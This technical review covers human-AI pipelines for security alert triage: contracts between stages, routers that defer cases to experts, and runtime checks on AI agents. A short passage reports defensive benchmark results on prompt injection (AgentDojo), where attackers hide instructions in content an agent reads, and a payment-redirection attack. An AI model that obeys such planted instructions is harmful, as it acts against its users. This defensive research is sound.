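The best score, 85.7%, represents five correct verdicts and two of caution. Half marks for caution inflate the low scores. An analyst who answered "caution" every time would score 50%, more than any of the three managed at the lowest level of competence. Because all seven records were attacks, an analyst who answered "intrusion" every time would score 100%, so the scores cannot be used to tell skill from suspicion. Tariq and colleagues did not report how SentinelBot did alone on these seven records, so it is impossible to tell what the conversation added.

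In the conversations, exploration worked better when the analyst had more relevant background, and Jordan gained less from that background than the others did. The first simulation, however, assumed the same resolution rate at every level of competence. The paper's only conversations suggest that the rate varies, but seven records are far too few to show how.

Tariq and colleagues present all this as a demonstration of feasibility. One of them read all 75 conversations, and they propose repeating the work with human experts. Each conversation took less than five minutes, including the time SentinelBot needed to run its code. They compare this with a survey by the security company CriticalStart, in which 78% of analysts reported spending more than ten minutes on an alert. But a language model reads a page of output almost instantly, so these times don't show how long a person would need. The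 scores are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old. Today's models would very likely score higher on the same records, but their scores would have the same flaws.

### Tests with people

A later version of the A2C paper appeared in *Expert Systems with Applications* in 2025. CSIRO's *Two Papers accepted in Prestigious Journals* (2025) says the paper's evidence includes "real-world cybersecurity studies" alongside the benchmarks and simulations, and CSIRO's *CINTEL for Cybersecurity* uses the same phrase. Neither announcement gives the number of participants, the tasks or the results, so readers can't judge from them how large the gain was or whether the studies ran the whole pipeline.

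In a separate experiment, reported in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, the same team (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) asked 34 people to sort emails into phishing and legitimate, and 24 to sort network records into intrusions and normal traffic. For the network records, the assistant was again SentinelBot, running on GPT-4. The participants in that task were studying or researching cybersecurity, but none had worked as a security analyst. Each judged two records alone and two with SentinelBot's help.

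| Condition | Phishing F1-score | Intrusion F1-score | Share of intrusions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 0.75 | 0.67 | 50% |
| People alone | 0.81 | 0.65 | 59% |
| People with the assistant | 0.84 | 0.77 | 75% |

In both tasks, people and the assistant together did better than either did alone, a form of complementarity that researchers have rarely observed. The evidence for intrusions is weak, though. Everyone judged the first two records without help and the next two with it, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The phishing task had a better design, with participants randomly assigned to start with or without the assistant, and it showed a smaller gain.

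The more important finding for A2C is how participants responded to advice. In the intrusion task, they corrected a wrong answer after good advice in 14 cases, gave up a right answer after bad advice in five, and kept a wrong answer despite good advice in six. In the phishing task, the counts were 14, three and eight. Participants were also more likely to follow the phishing assistant when it sounded certain, whether or not it was right.

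A resolution rate describes only the first kind of case. For an exploration stage staffed by real people, a team would also need to know how often the conversation leads an expert to abandon a correct answer. The ratio of 14 to five should not be applied directly to A2C, because these participants were not experts and the records had not been selected for being too hard to settle alone. But it does show that conversation can lead people to abandon correct answers.

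Working analysts may not use an assistant as a last stage. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts put to a language model over ten months, or about seven per analyst per month if all 45 took part throughout. They found that analysts used the model on demand, to help them make sense of what they were looking at. According to CSIRO, the tasks included interpreting alerts, analysing code and polishing reports, while the analysts made the judgement calls themselves. The study does not establish whether their decisions improved.

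In A2C's diagram the assistant comes after the expert, but in this field study it looks more like a tool that the expert uses at any point, which makes it hard to draw a boundary between the two. A team that replaced the assistant would therefore also change the expert stage, and could no longer rely on earlier measurements of how its analysts perform "alone".

### What A2C shows about modularity

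A2C shows that a router and a classifier can be built separately and still work together. Tariq and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier and compared four routers on each dataset without redesigning either to suit the other. On KDDCup99, the weakest router was right 79.54% of the time and the best 96.41%, so it is useful to be able to swap routers.

However, the researchers put only the best router and the best classifier for each dataset into the complete pipeline. They compared the parts before assembly and did not report how replacing one affected the whole. The effect would have been easy to predict in the simulation, because the simulated expert follows the same rule whatever the other stages do. With real analysts it is an open question, because they see the classifier's probabilities. Two replacement classifiers with identical accuracy on familiar attacks might affect analysts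 differently when an attack is unfamiliar. One that spread its probabilities evenly might leave them appropriately unsure, while one that put 95% on a single wrong label might mislead them.

A direct test would keep the router and the analysts, swap the classifier for another of equal accuracy, and compare the analysts' accuracy on the same deferred alerts. If their accuracy stayed the same, the team would have some reason to treat the classifier as a module. If it changed, the team could remove the probabilities from the interface and repeat the comparison.

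The tests also don't check whether experts know when to ask for help. A2C leaves this decision to the expert, who in effect acts as a second router. The simulated expert makes it perfectly, recognising every case that is beyond it and sending them all to exploration. Real analysts are sometimes wrong without suspecting it. In the invented example, analysts receive 220 alerts a day and get 58 of them wrong, 4 familiar and 54 unfamiliar. If they recognised all 58 as too hard and exploration resolved half, the team would gain 29 right answers a day. If they recognised only 20 and confidently mislabelled the other 38, the team would gain 10 at the same resolution rate.

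## Writing a contract for each stage

The simulated expert in A2C was equally accurate however many cases arrived. Real analysts are unlikely to be, so a measurement of their accuracy is of little use to the rest of a pipeline without the conditions under which it was taken. A stage's contract includes both, and if every stage has one, a team can check whether the stages fit together before connecting them.

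### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers usually write an assume-guarantee contract as a pair (A, G), where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, define a stage as satisfying the contract if G holds in every possible run in which A holds, so the contract requires nothing of runs in which A fails.

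Contracts are easier to combine in standard form, which replaces G with "G holds or A fails". Exactly the same stages satisfy the contract as before. The new wording just makes explicit that, as *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) notes, the guarantee counts as met whenever the assumption fails. Two contracts in standard form combine as follows:

G = G₁ and G₂

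A = (A₁ and A₂), or not (G₁ and G₂)

The first line means that the two stages together guarantee everything that each guarantees alone. In the second line, a broken guarantee counts as one way of meeting the assumption. This removes any assumption that one stage already satisfies for the other.

Suppose a router guarantees that it sends only familiar alerts to the classifier if the logs are complete, and the classifier guarantees correct labels if the alerts are familiar. When the logs are complete, an unfamiliar alert can reach the classifier only if the router has broken its guarantee. The second half of the rule covers that case, so the combined assumption holds whenever the logs are complete, and nobody outside the pair has to supply familiar alerts. If an unfamiliar alert gets through despite complete logs, the rule places the fault with the pair rather than its surroundings. *Contract-Based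 Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the same rule for any number of stages.

For stages in a line, a simpler test is whether each stage's guarantee implies the next stage's assumption. *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) applies this test to an inspection rover with an obstacle detector, a route planner and an agent that chooses the shortest route. Cardoso and colleagues proved that a model of the planner meets its contract, but they would test the detector rather than prove it correct, because it may contain a learned component. The planner's proof assumes that the detector reports obstacles correctly. Testing cannot establish this for every scene, so the conclusion about the whole rover is only as well supported as the tests of its detector.

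Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, describe checking, before connecting anything, that some stage could meet the guarantee and that some surroundings could satisfy the assumption. They also let one contract replace another only if the new one assumes no more and guarantees no less.

### Stages that are sometimes wrong

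No classifier or analyst is right every time, so contracts for them need probabilities. Delahaye and Caillaud attach a probability to the contract as a whole. A supplier might have to show, for example, that 90% of runs satisfy it. Li and colleagues put the probability inside the guarantee, such as requiring more than 80% confidence that a room is comfortable. This second form suits decision pipelines better because one stage can have different rates for different guarantees.

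A single probability for the whole contract can also make a stage look better than it is. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, defines this probability as the chance that a run satisfies "if A, then G", so runs in which A fails count as successes. Suppose A holds for 100 of 1,000 cases and the stage gets 50 of those 100 wrong. The stage satisfies its contract in 95% of all cases but is right in only half of the cases where A holds. A team should report accuracy on the cases where A holds, and separately how often A holds.

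Combining probabilities is harder. Delahaye and Caillaud prove that if two stages satisfy their contracts with probabilities β₁ and β₂, together they satisfy the combined contract with probability at least β₁ × β₂. But the proof requires the stages to have separate random inputs, with neither stage controlling the other's. An alert pipeline doesn't meet this condition, because the router chooses the classifier's cases and the analysts see the classifier's probabilities.

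*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how closely the failures of two stages can be linked. In 18,000 trials, one AI agent handed work to another and a fixed program scored the results. When the agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the trials in which at least one failed. Giving the second agent a different model significantly weakened the link, but choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

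Whether correlated failures help or hurt depends on what the second stage is for. Suppose two stages are each right 90% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. If they always fail together, both are right 90% of the time and both are wrong 10% of the time. In that case, multiplying the stages' individual rates underestimates how often a chain works when both stages must succeed. It also underestimates, by a factor of ten, how often a checker misses the first stage's mistakes.

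A team that knows nothing about the dependence between its stages can still calculate a floor. If m stages have success rates p₁ to pₘ, they all succeed with probability at least

p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)

or zero if that is negative. For two stages at 90% the floor is 80%, but for four stages at 75% it is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues raise the floor by measuring how often stages succeed or fail together. On data from a four-stage pipeline, adding more of these measurements raised it from about 25% to 41%.

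### What an interface should carry

A contract is of little use if the interface leaves out something the next stage needs. In *CONTINUITY*, a design for connecting the security controls around AI agents, Zheng and Yang (2026) prove that if a later decision depends on information that an earlier stage drops, two cases that need different decisions can look identical. The later stage must then refuse both or risk getting one wrong.

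For the alert pipeline, this suggests an interface with at least six items.

| Item | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Password-guessing attack" | The next stage repeats the work |
| Calibrated confidence | Labels marked 0.8 are right about 80% of the time | People have to learn what each new model's scores mean |
| Option to abstain | "No known attack fits" | An unfamiliar alert gets a wrong label |
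| Evidence | The log items and the router's reasons | Nobody can check the label |
| Origin | Which machine or stage produced each item | An analyst counts the same evidence twice |
| Version | The log format, the classifier and its list of attacks | A change to one stage goes unnoticed by the others |

A stage's contract must distinguish abstaining from a negative answer. In Zheng and Yang's design, a request with missing evidence goes to review, while one with an invalid signature or an expired permission is blocked outright. Similarly, an alert labelled "no known attack fits" should go to an analyst, while one labelled "harmless" may be closed.

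Zheng and Yang also treat the rules in a contract as versioned code, and a permission issued under an old policy stops working when the policy changes. The invented team could stop the router whenever the router and the classifier have different versions of the list of known attacks.

Adding information to a stage's interface conflicts somewhat with Parnas's advice that an interface should reveal as little as possible. Later stages may come to rely on each extra item, and a replacement must then supply it. A reasonable compromise is to show the evidence for a decision but hide how the model works internally.

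### The alert team's contracts

So far, the invented team's analysts have been equally accurate at any workload. Their contract guarantees their accuracy only for a stated mix of cases and up to 250 cases a day.

| Invented example | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Router | At most 800 familiar and 200 unfamiliar alerts a day; the agreed log format; the same list of attacks as the classifier | At least 95% of familiar alerts go to the classifier and at least 90% of unfamiliar alerts go to the analysts |
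| Classifier | The alert is familiar and in the agreed log format | At least 98% of labels are right, and the probabilities are calibrated |
| Analysts | At most 250 cases a day, of which at most 85% are unfamiliar; access to the full log record | At least 73% of findings are right |

The 73% comes from the least favourable mix the contract allows, which is 15% familiar cases and 85% unfamiliar ones. With that mix, the analysts should get 0.15 × 90% + 0.85 × 70% = 73% right.

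The original router sends them 40 familiar and 180 unfamiliar alerts. The total of 220 is below the limit of 250, and the unfamiliar share of 82% is below the limit of 85%, so both assumptions hold and the guarantee applies.

The margin is small. If the number of alerts grew and the proportions stayed the same, the analysts would reach 250 cases at about 1,136 alerts a day. The mix of cases could also change on a day when the router did unusually well. If it deferred only 20 familiar alerts, 90% of the analysts' 200 cases would be unfamiliar and their expected accuracy would fall to 72%. The router's guarantee allows this because it sets only minimum rates. The team could instead set a range for the router's rates, or give the analysts a separate guarantee for each kind of alert.

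Every day, 20 of the classifier's 780 alerts are unfamiliar, which violates its assumption. Its guarantee does not cover them, so anyone combining these contracts must add those 20 errors separately. They fall within the 10% that the router's contract allows.

The analysts' limit resembles the budgets in *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework that sets resource limits and a required quality for AI agents, and automatically stops an agent that exceeds its limits. A security team can't ignore every case after the 250th, so its contract should also specify whether extra cases wait until the next day or go to another team.

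### Checking contracts while AI agents work

AI agents are language models that act by calling software tools, and their contracts usually concern these calls. *Soteria* (2026) gives each tool one condition on its inputs and another on its results. It also has rules that span several calls, such as one that lets an agent cancel a reservation only after looking it up.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks each of an agent's calls against contracts before the call runs. One example contract requires approval before a refund and limits the amount to $42. If the agent tries to refund $50, ContrAgent blocks the call and returns an explanation. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same record always produces the same verdict. Each verdict also distinguishes a broken guarantee from a failed assumption,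 which a team needs to know to trace a fault.

In their main live test, they gave a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent 40 tasks in each of seven customer service areas. The rules permitted only some of these tasks.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
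| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Under ContrAgent, the agent completed 68% of permitted tasks, down from 90%. This is some evidence that a team can change the model without weakening rule enforcement, although it would have to measure the agent's performance again.

Three other tests used recorded runs:

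- AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Across 22 models, ContrAgent cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. A version with rules derived from the attacks themselves reached 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues scored it on those same attacks.
- R-Judge contains 571 records of safe and unsafe behaviour. ContrAgent's F1-score was 91.8%, compared with about 89% for people.
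- τ²-bench tests customer-service agents. Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the area, but never without breaking a rule at least once. The main cause was a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures were 19% to 59%.

These models are old, which affects the completion rates more than the checks. A more lasting limitation is that ContrAgent can enforce only written rules, and only on what appears in tool calls. Of the AgentDojo attacks that got past it, 82% involved no malicious tool call. The contracts caught 75.1% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from the customer-service test. Giving the checker perfect information about the most influential fact raised this only to 75.4%, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the contracts.

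### Combining contracts across stages

ContrAgent checks each contract separately, and Xiao and colleagues leave combining contracts across agents to future work. Zheng and Yang show why separate checks may not be enough. Suppose a policy check approves a payment to a merchant's alias. An adapter, a program that translates the alias into an account number, then substitutes an attacker's account. The adapter's signature is valid and the type of payment is allowed, so every check passes even though there is no evidence that the account belongs to the alias.

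Zheng and Yang give seven conditions that are together sufficient to prevent such failures:

1. The request and its authority come from a verified source.
2. Each stage receives the guarantees it needs from earlier stages.
3. Security-relevant items stay the same or change only in ways that an independent check confirms.
4. No stage gains authority or makes untrusted data trusted without separate permission.
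5. The action carried out is exactly the action approved.
6. The permission is still valid and unused at the moment of action.
7. Every route to the action passes through the final check.

They tested their prototype on 32 kinds of fault in four settings, with 20 variations of each combination, for a total of 2,560 attacks. None caused a harmful action. The prototype also completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for review. The best of the incomplete designs, which combined a policy check with an exact match at the final step, let through 65.6% of the attacks. Removing a single check from the full design made between 4 and 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting vulnerable again, except for one check that the others duplicated. Producing and checking the evidence for an action took about 7 milliseconds.

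The test did not run a language model. Zheng and Yang, co-founders of the company ZAST.AI, designed both the faults and the defence, and they warn against reading the zero as a real-world failure rate. The result shows that two sensible checks can leave a large gap when nothing verifies what happens between them. Even the full design cannot detect an error in a source it trusts. If the directory of aliases is wrong, the payment goes to the wrong account even though all its evidence is in order.

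In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent acting in the world needs at least three separately certified layers, because the information each layer needs becomes available at a different time. Their example is a care-home robot instructed to visit three rooms. A user layer checks the plan against the instructions and the home's rules before the robot moves. An operational layer checks whether the robot may act under current conditions, and blocks entry to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A functional layer limits speed and force as the robot moves. Each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption.

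Bensalem and colleagues argue against having one component make all three checks, because this would only hide the boundaries and make the checks harder to audit separately.

The proposal is a position paper with no experiments, and its numbers are illustrative. With success rates of 95%, 90% and 92% for the three layers, the floor for the whole is 77.0%, and multiplying the rates gives 78.7% if the layers are independent. But the user layer may remove plans that would have caused trouble later. If the later layers then succeed on 94% and 96% of what reaches them, the result is

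0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857

This product does not assume independence, because each rate covers only cases that passed the earlier layers. Another of the paper's formulas is wrong. It starts with the floor, adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together, and presents the result, 83.0%, as a lower bound. The exact figure from the same inputs is 82.6%, so the formula gives an upper bound.

The argument for three layers depends partly on physical movement, which sorting alerts does not involve. The product is more useful to the alert team. It implies that the team should measure its analysts' accuracy on the cases the router sends them, because their accuracy on a random sample of alerts could be quite different.

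### When a model has no full specification

A stage's contract needs to state only the properties that other stages rely on. The team can state many of these exactly, even though, as Wu and colleagues object, a trained model has no explicit specification of what it does. If the team could write down exactly what makes a network record an attack, it might not need a classifier.

| Property in the invented pipeline | How the team can establish it |
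|---|---|
| Every label is on the agreed list or is an abstention | Check every case |
| The log format and the list of attacks have the right versions | Check every case |
| At most 250 cases a day reach the analysts | Count them |
| At least 98% of labels on familiar alerts are right | Measure on a sample |
| The classifier's probabilities are calibrated | Measure on a sample |
| At least 73% of the analysts' findings are right | Measure on a sample |

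A measurement applies only to cases like those in the sample, and it has a margin of error. If the classifier labels 980 of 1,000 test alerts correctly, its true rate is probably between about 97% and 99%. The team should therefore guarantee 97%, because the true rate may be below 98%. Bensalem and colleagues add that when the underlying model changes, the team can keep the structure of the contracts but must estimate the probabilities again.

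Assumptions can also fail after testing ends. Cardoso and colleagues suggest using the contracts to generate monitors that could warn an operator or trigger a safe response. For the alert team, the number of cases and the versions are easy to monitor. It is harder to check that the classifier receives only familiar alerts, because any unfamiliar ones it receives are those the router mistook for familiar. A second automatic test might miss the same alerts.

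A random audit is a better option. Suppose the analysts also investigate 20 of the classifier's 780 alerts each day, chosen at random. Their workload would rise to 240 cases, still within the limit. The audit would include about 15 unfamiliar alerts a month, although the analysts would misjudge some of them. That is enough to detect a large increase in the router's mistakes within a month, but not within a day.

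The team must also decide what to do when a monitor finds that an assumption has failed. Under a standard contract, the guarantee then no longer applies at all, even though analysts can still do useful work on the 251st case. Bensalem and colleagues propose contracts in which a small breach of the assumption weakens the guarantee only slightly. This requires a way to measure the size of a breach, which is straightforward for a daily count but does not yet exist for the meaning of text. The team could measure its analysts' accuracy on busier days and write a second, weaker guarantee for those days.

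## Deciding which stage handles each case

In the invented example, the analysts' contract covers at most 250 cases a day, so it matters which cases the router sends them. Sending the cases the classifier is least sure about is the obvious method, but it can make the pipeline perform worse than it would with no analysts.

### The best rule for a fixed model

The method goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 study of systems that can decline to answer. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a fixed loss of c, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c. With c = 0.1, it answers when that chance is at least 90% and otherwise declines.

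Chow's rule treats every abstention as equally costly. In a decision pipeline this is rarely true, because the expert who receives the case may also get it wrong, and more often on some cases than on others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore count the expert's mistakes as part of the cost. For a model that is already finished, the best rule is to defer a case if

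expected loss of the model − expected loss of the expert > c

where c is now only the cost of asking, such as the expert's time. If all mistakes are equally bad, the rule becomes

P(expert is right) − P(model is right) > c

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that no other rule gives a lower total of mistakes and penalties for asking. The version with losses is more useful in security, where missing an attack is usually worse than investigating a false alarm.

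Here is an invented example with two cases and room to defer only one.

| Invented example | Model is right | Expert is right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Case 2 | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.15 |

A confidence threshold defers case 1 to the expert, because the model is less sure of it. The mean accuracy is then (0.55 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.675, which is lower than the 0.70 the model would achieve with no expert. The best rule defers case 2 instead, for a mean of (0.60 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.775.

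A team can apply the rule without putting a price on its experts' time. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, any cap on the share of deferred cases corresponds to some value of c. The team can rank cases by expected gain and defer those with the highest gain first, until it reaches the cap or the gain reaches zero.

The rule also gives a threshold for the invented alert team. Let p be the probability that an alert is unfamiliar, given what the router can see. The analysts are right on 70% of unfamiliar alerts and 90% of familiar ones, and the classifier on 0% and 98%. Deferring the alert changes the chance of a right answer by

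0.70p − 0.08(1 − p) = 0.78p − 0.08

This is positive whenever p is above about 10%, so the router should defer many alerts even though they are probably familiar. If the team values an analyst's time on one alert at a tenth of the value of a right answer, the threshold rises to about 23%.

These thresholds depend on how accurate the other stages are. If the analysts got only 40% of unfamiliar alerts right, the 10% threshold would rise to 17%. So even a router like A2C's, which exchanges no information with the classifier, has a setting that someone should recalculate when another stage changes.

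### When confidence is enough

Simple confidence thresholds often work well in cascades, in which a small model passes hard cases to a larger one. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that a threshold matches the best rule if ranking the cases by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second. This is guaranteed when the second model is equally likely to be right on every case, because then only the first model's chance of being right affects the ranking.

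They also built three situations in which confidence thresholds do badly:

- **A specialist.** A general image classifier could defer to a model trained on every dog picture but only 2% or 4% of the other pictures. The threshold sent the specialist many pictures of other things, which it was bad at.
- **Wrong labels.** The researchers gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 classes. Both models were then equally poor on those classes, but the threshold kept deferring them and wasted the larger model's time.
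- **A change in the mix of cases.** Both models learned from 500 images of each common class and 50 of each rare one, then faced equal numbers of each. The larger model coped better with the rare classes, and the smaller model's confidence was a poor guide to this.

In all three settings, a small network trained to predict the benefit of deferring gave better results over a range of deferral rates. It used only the first model's output probabilities, so it could decide whether to defer without running the second model. This works only if the second model's mistakes are predictable. When the researchers gave the dog specialist 8% of the other pictures, its mistakes became harder to predict, and one version of the router fitted its training data well but failed on new images.

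The "experts" in these experiments were neural networks. Human experts are probably more like the dog specialist than an expert with constant accuracy, since analysts know some systems and attacks better than others. A team can check this by having its experts decide a random sample of cases. If their accuracy hardly varies with the type of case, a confidence threshold will probably be enough.

### Separate, dependent and integrated routers

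*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* classifies routers by how they connect to the model. A separate router uses only the case. A dependent router also uses the model's output, as a confidence threshold does. An integrated router is part of the model, which has an extra output meaning "defer".

| Router | Accuracy | Ease of replacement | Ease of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Good at spotting unfamiliar cases, but usually misses familiar ones that the model finds hard | Router and model are replaceable separately if they agree on what is familiar | Engineers can test it without the model |
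| Dependent | Can spot cases the model finds hard, if its confidence is reliable | A new model needs a new threshold or a retrained router | Engineers must test it with its model |
| Integrated | Potentially the best, because each part adapts to the other | Both must be replaced together | Engineers can test only the combination |

The alert pipeline shows why a team might want more than one router. Two known attacks can leave similar traces in the logs, and the classifier may then divide its probability between them. A dependent router can detect this, but a separate one usually can't. Most classifiers learn the boundaries between known classes, not how common an input is, so they can give a high probability to a known attack even when the input is unlike anything in their training data. The invented team could therefore use a separate router to catch unfamiliar alerts, then a dependent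 one to catch familiar alerts on which the classifier is uncertain. If the team replaced the classifier but kept the same list of attacks, it would need to readjust only the dependent router.

Another drawback of integrated routers is that changing the share of cases they defer can mean retraining the whole model, whereas changing a threshold takes a moment. This matters to a team whose staffing varies from day to day.

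Testing a router alone also has limits. One measure in the survey is the share of cases that the model either keeps and gets right or defers and would have got wrong. It shows whether the router can find the model's mistakes, but not whether deferring them helps, because a router can score 100% even if the expert gets every deferred case wrong.

### Training the model and the router together

Mozannar and Sontag train an integrated router. Their network has one output for each label and one for deferring, and it chooses whichever has the highest probability. Suppose it gives probability q to the correct label and d to deferring. The loss on a training case is

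−log q − m log d

where m is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 otherwise. When the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, and the network learns the label in the usual way. When the expert was right, the network can reduce its loss by favouring either the label or deferral. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss leads to the best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough network.

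When a classifier has limited capacity or data, training it together with the router keeps it from using them on cases the expert will handle. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with a classifier that can only draw straight lines between classes. A straight line works well for one group of cases but is too simple for the other, which the expert finds easy. Training the classifier alone produces a compromise that does badly on both groups. With joint training, the router sends the complicated group to the expert, and the classifier only has to fit the other.

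One study compared joint training with two separately trained models, a classifier to predict the label and a second model to predict whether the expert would be right. For each case, the system with separate models used the classifier or the expert, whichever it estimated was more likely to be right.

| Test | Expert | Gain from joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, straight-line models | Simulated | 6.4 points |
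| CIFAR-10 images, full training set | Simulated | 1.0 point on average |
| CIFAR-10 images, 2,000 training examples | Simulated | 7.8 points |
| CIFAR-100 images | Simulated | 1.6 points on average, for experts who knew 30 to 90 of the 100 classes |
| CIFAR-10 images with human labels | Sampled from crowdworkers' answers | 1.2 points |
| Offensive tweets | Simulated | 0.5 points |

The large gains from joint training come from small models and small training sets. The gain on tweets is close to the variation between runs. On the images with human labels, the jointly trained system was 1.2 points more accurate than the separately trained one, but it deferred 48% of cases instead of 21%, which took more than twice as much of the expert's time.

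The tweet test also showed that testing stages separately can miss unfairness in the combined system. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often each system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for an expert they had designed to be fair. When they combined the two using the separately trained router, the gap grew to 0.449. With a different expert, who made more mistakes on the other tweets, it fell to 0.151. Neither result was predictable from the separate gaps, because the router determined which tweets the classifier and the expert each judged. Joint training did not significantly reduce the gap.

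### Adding a router to a finished model

Teams often can't retrain the model, because a supplier owns it or retraining would cost too much, but they can still train a router for it. Jitkrittum and colleagues took the direct approach of predicting how much better the expert would do than the model on each case.

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the training data two sets of weights, one favouring cases the model handles well and the other cases the expert handles well. Each weight is exp(−loss/γ), where a smaller γ penalises mistakes more heavily. A small network then learns to tell the two weighted datasets apart. The network's score for a new case estimates the ratio of the model's weight to the expert's, and the router defers the case to the expert if the ratio is low.

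In the two invented cases, a right answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong one has a loss of 1. If γ is 0.5, a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong one has a weight of about 0.135. On case 1, the model's average weight is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.135 = 0.654 and the expert's is 0.611, so the ratio is 1.07. On case 2, the weights are 0.827 and 0.957, so the ratio is 0.86. The router defers case 2 first because its ratio is lower, and the best rule does the same. In practice, the network estimates the ratio from the case itself, without consulting the expert.

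The team can change the threshold to defer more or fewer cases without retraining, but the method's formal guarantees apply to only one penalty for asking the expert at a time. Soen and colleagues tested it on general and medical images, using neural networks, usually larger ones, as the experts. On clean data it did about as well as other methods. With wrong labels, uneven classes or specialist experts, it usually came first or second, and it consistently beat deferring by a confidence threshold. Predicting the expert's advantage directly did better in two of these settings but failed badly in another.

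*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) measured what a team loses by training the classifier before the router. On pictures of clothing, with 8, 16 or 32 experts to choose from, training the classifier and router jointly in one shared network beat training them jointly in two separate networks by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Joint training of two networks was no better than training the classifier first and the router afterwards, with a difference of less than 0.1 points. In this test, the gain came from sharing a network, not from training both parts at once. But when the parts share a network, a team can't replace one without the other.

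Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) provide training losses with formal guarantees for both one-step and two-step training. In two-step training, where the router is added to a finished classifier, the guarantee covers only the choice between that classifier and the experts, so it does not improve a poor classifier.

### Routing to new experts

All these routers learn from particular experts' past decisions, but security teams work in shifts and people leave. A router trained on one analyst's record may send the next analyst the wrong cases.

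Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, train a router that receives, along with each new case, a small set of cases the current expert has already decided and their correct answers. The set contained 50 cases for everyday images and traffic signs, and 140 for skin lesions. One version gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, so it can defer a picture of a car to someone who is good at cars but poor overall. A hospital could collect the set by asking a visiting doctor to diagnose a few old cases before a shift.

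Tailor and colleagues trained the router with ten synthetic experts, then replaced five of them with new synthetic ones for the test. The router was clearly better than one trained on the average expert when the experts had different specialities, but its advantage shrank as they became more alike. The method depends on new experts resembling those used in training and on nobody's abilities changing afterwards.

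Fifty cases are enough to detect a large difference in ability but not a small one. If an analyst's true accuracy were 73%, their measured accuracy on 50 cases would typically fall between 61% and 85%. Estimates for a single kind of attack would be even less precise.

When Tailor and colleagues gave the router no past decisions, it left nearly 99% of cases to the classifier. They consider this safe, since the router has no information about the expert. It would be dangerous for the alert team, because the classifier is wrong on every unfamiliar alert. The router's contract should therefore require a set of past decisions for each analyst, and specify a different default for analysts who have none.

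Collecting expert decisions is expensive. Standard training needs every expert's answer on every training case, so DeSalvo and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, propose asking only some experts about each one. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) replaces the trained router with conformal prediction, a method that produces a set of labels likely to include the right one. It sends ambiguous cases to the expert who is best at telling apart the labels in the set. With little training data, this approach matched or beat trained routers while using up to 91.3% fewer expert labels. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) instead keeps training the router while it is in use, as the available experts change. In an image test, it was more accurate than a confidence threshold that chose among the available experts at random.

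### Respecting limits on experts' time

A fixed threshold does not adjust to how busy the experts are. If the invented team received 1,500 alerts one day in the usual proportions, its router would send the analysts 330 cases, over their limit of 250. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that when capacity is limited, the cost of deferring a case depends on the current situation. The best rule should raise c as the queue grows.

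With several experts, assigning each case in turn to the best available person can also lower overall accuracy. Suppose two analysts can each take one of two cases. Ana has a 0.95 probability of being right on the first case and 0.90 on the second, while Ben's probabilities are 0.90 and 0.55. Giving Ana the first case because she is better at it leaves the second to Ben, for a mean accuracy of 0.75. Swapping them raises the mean to 0.90.

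Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, solve this problem for whole batches of cases. Their system, DeCCaF, has three separately built parts:

1. A classifier estimates the probability of each label.
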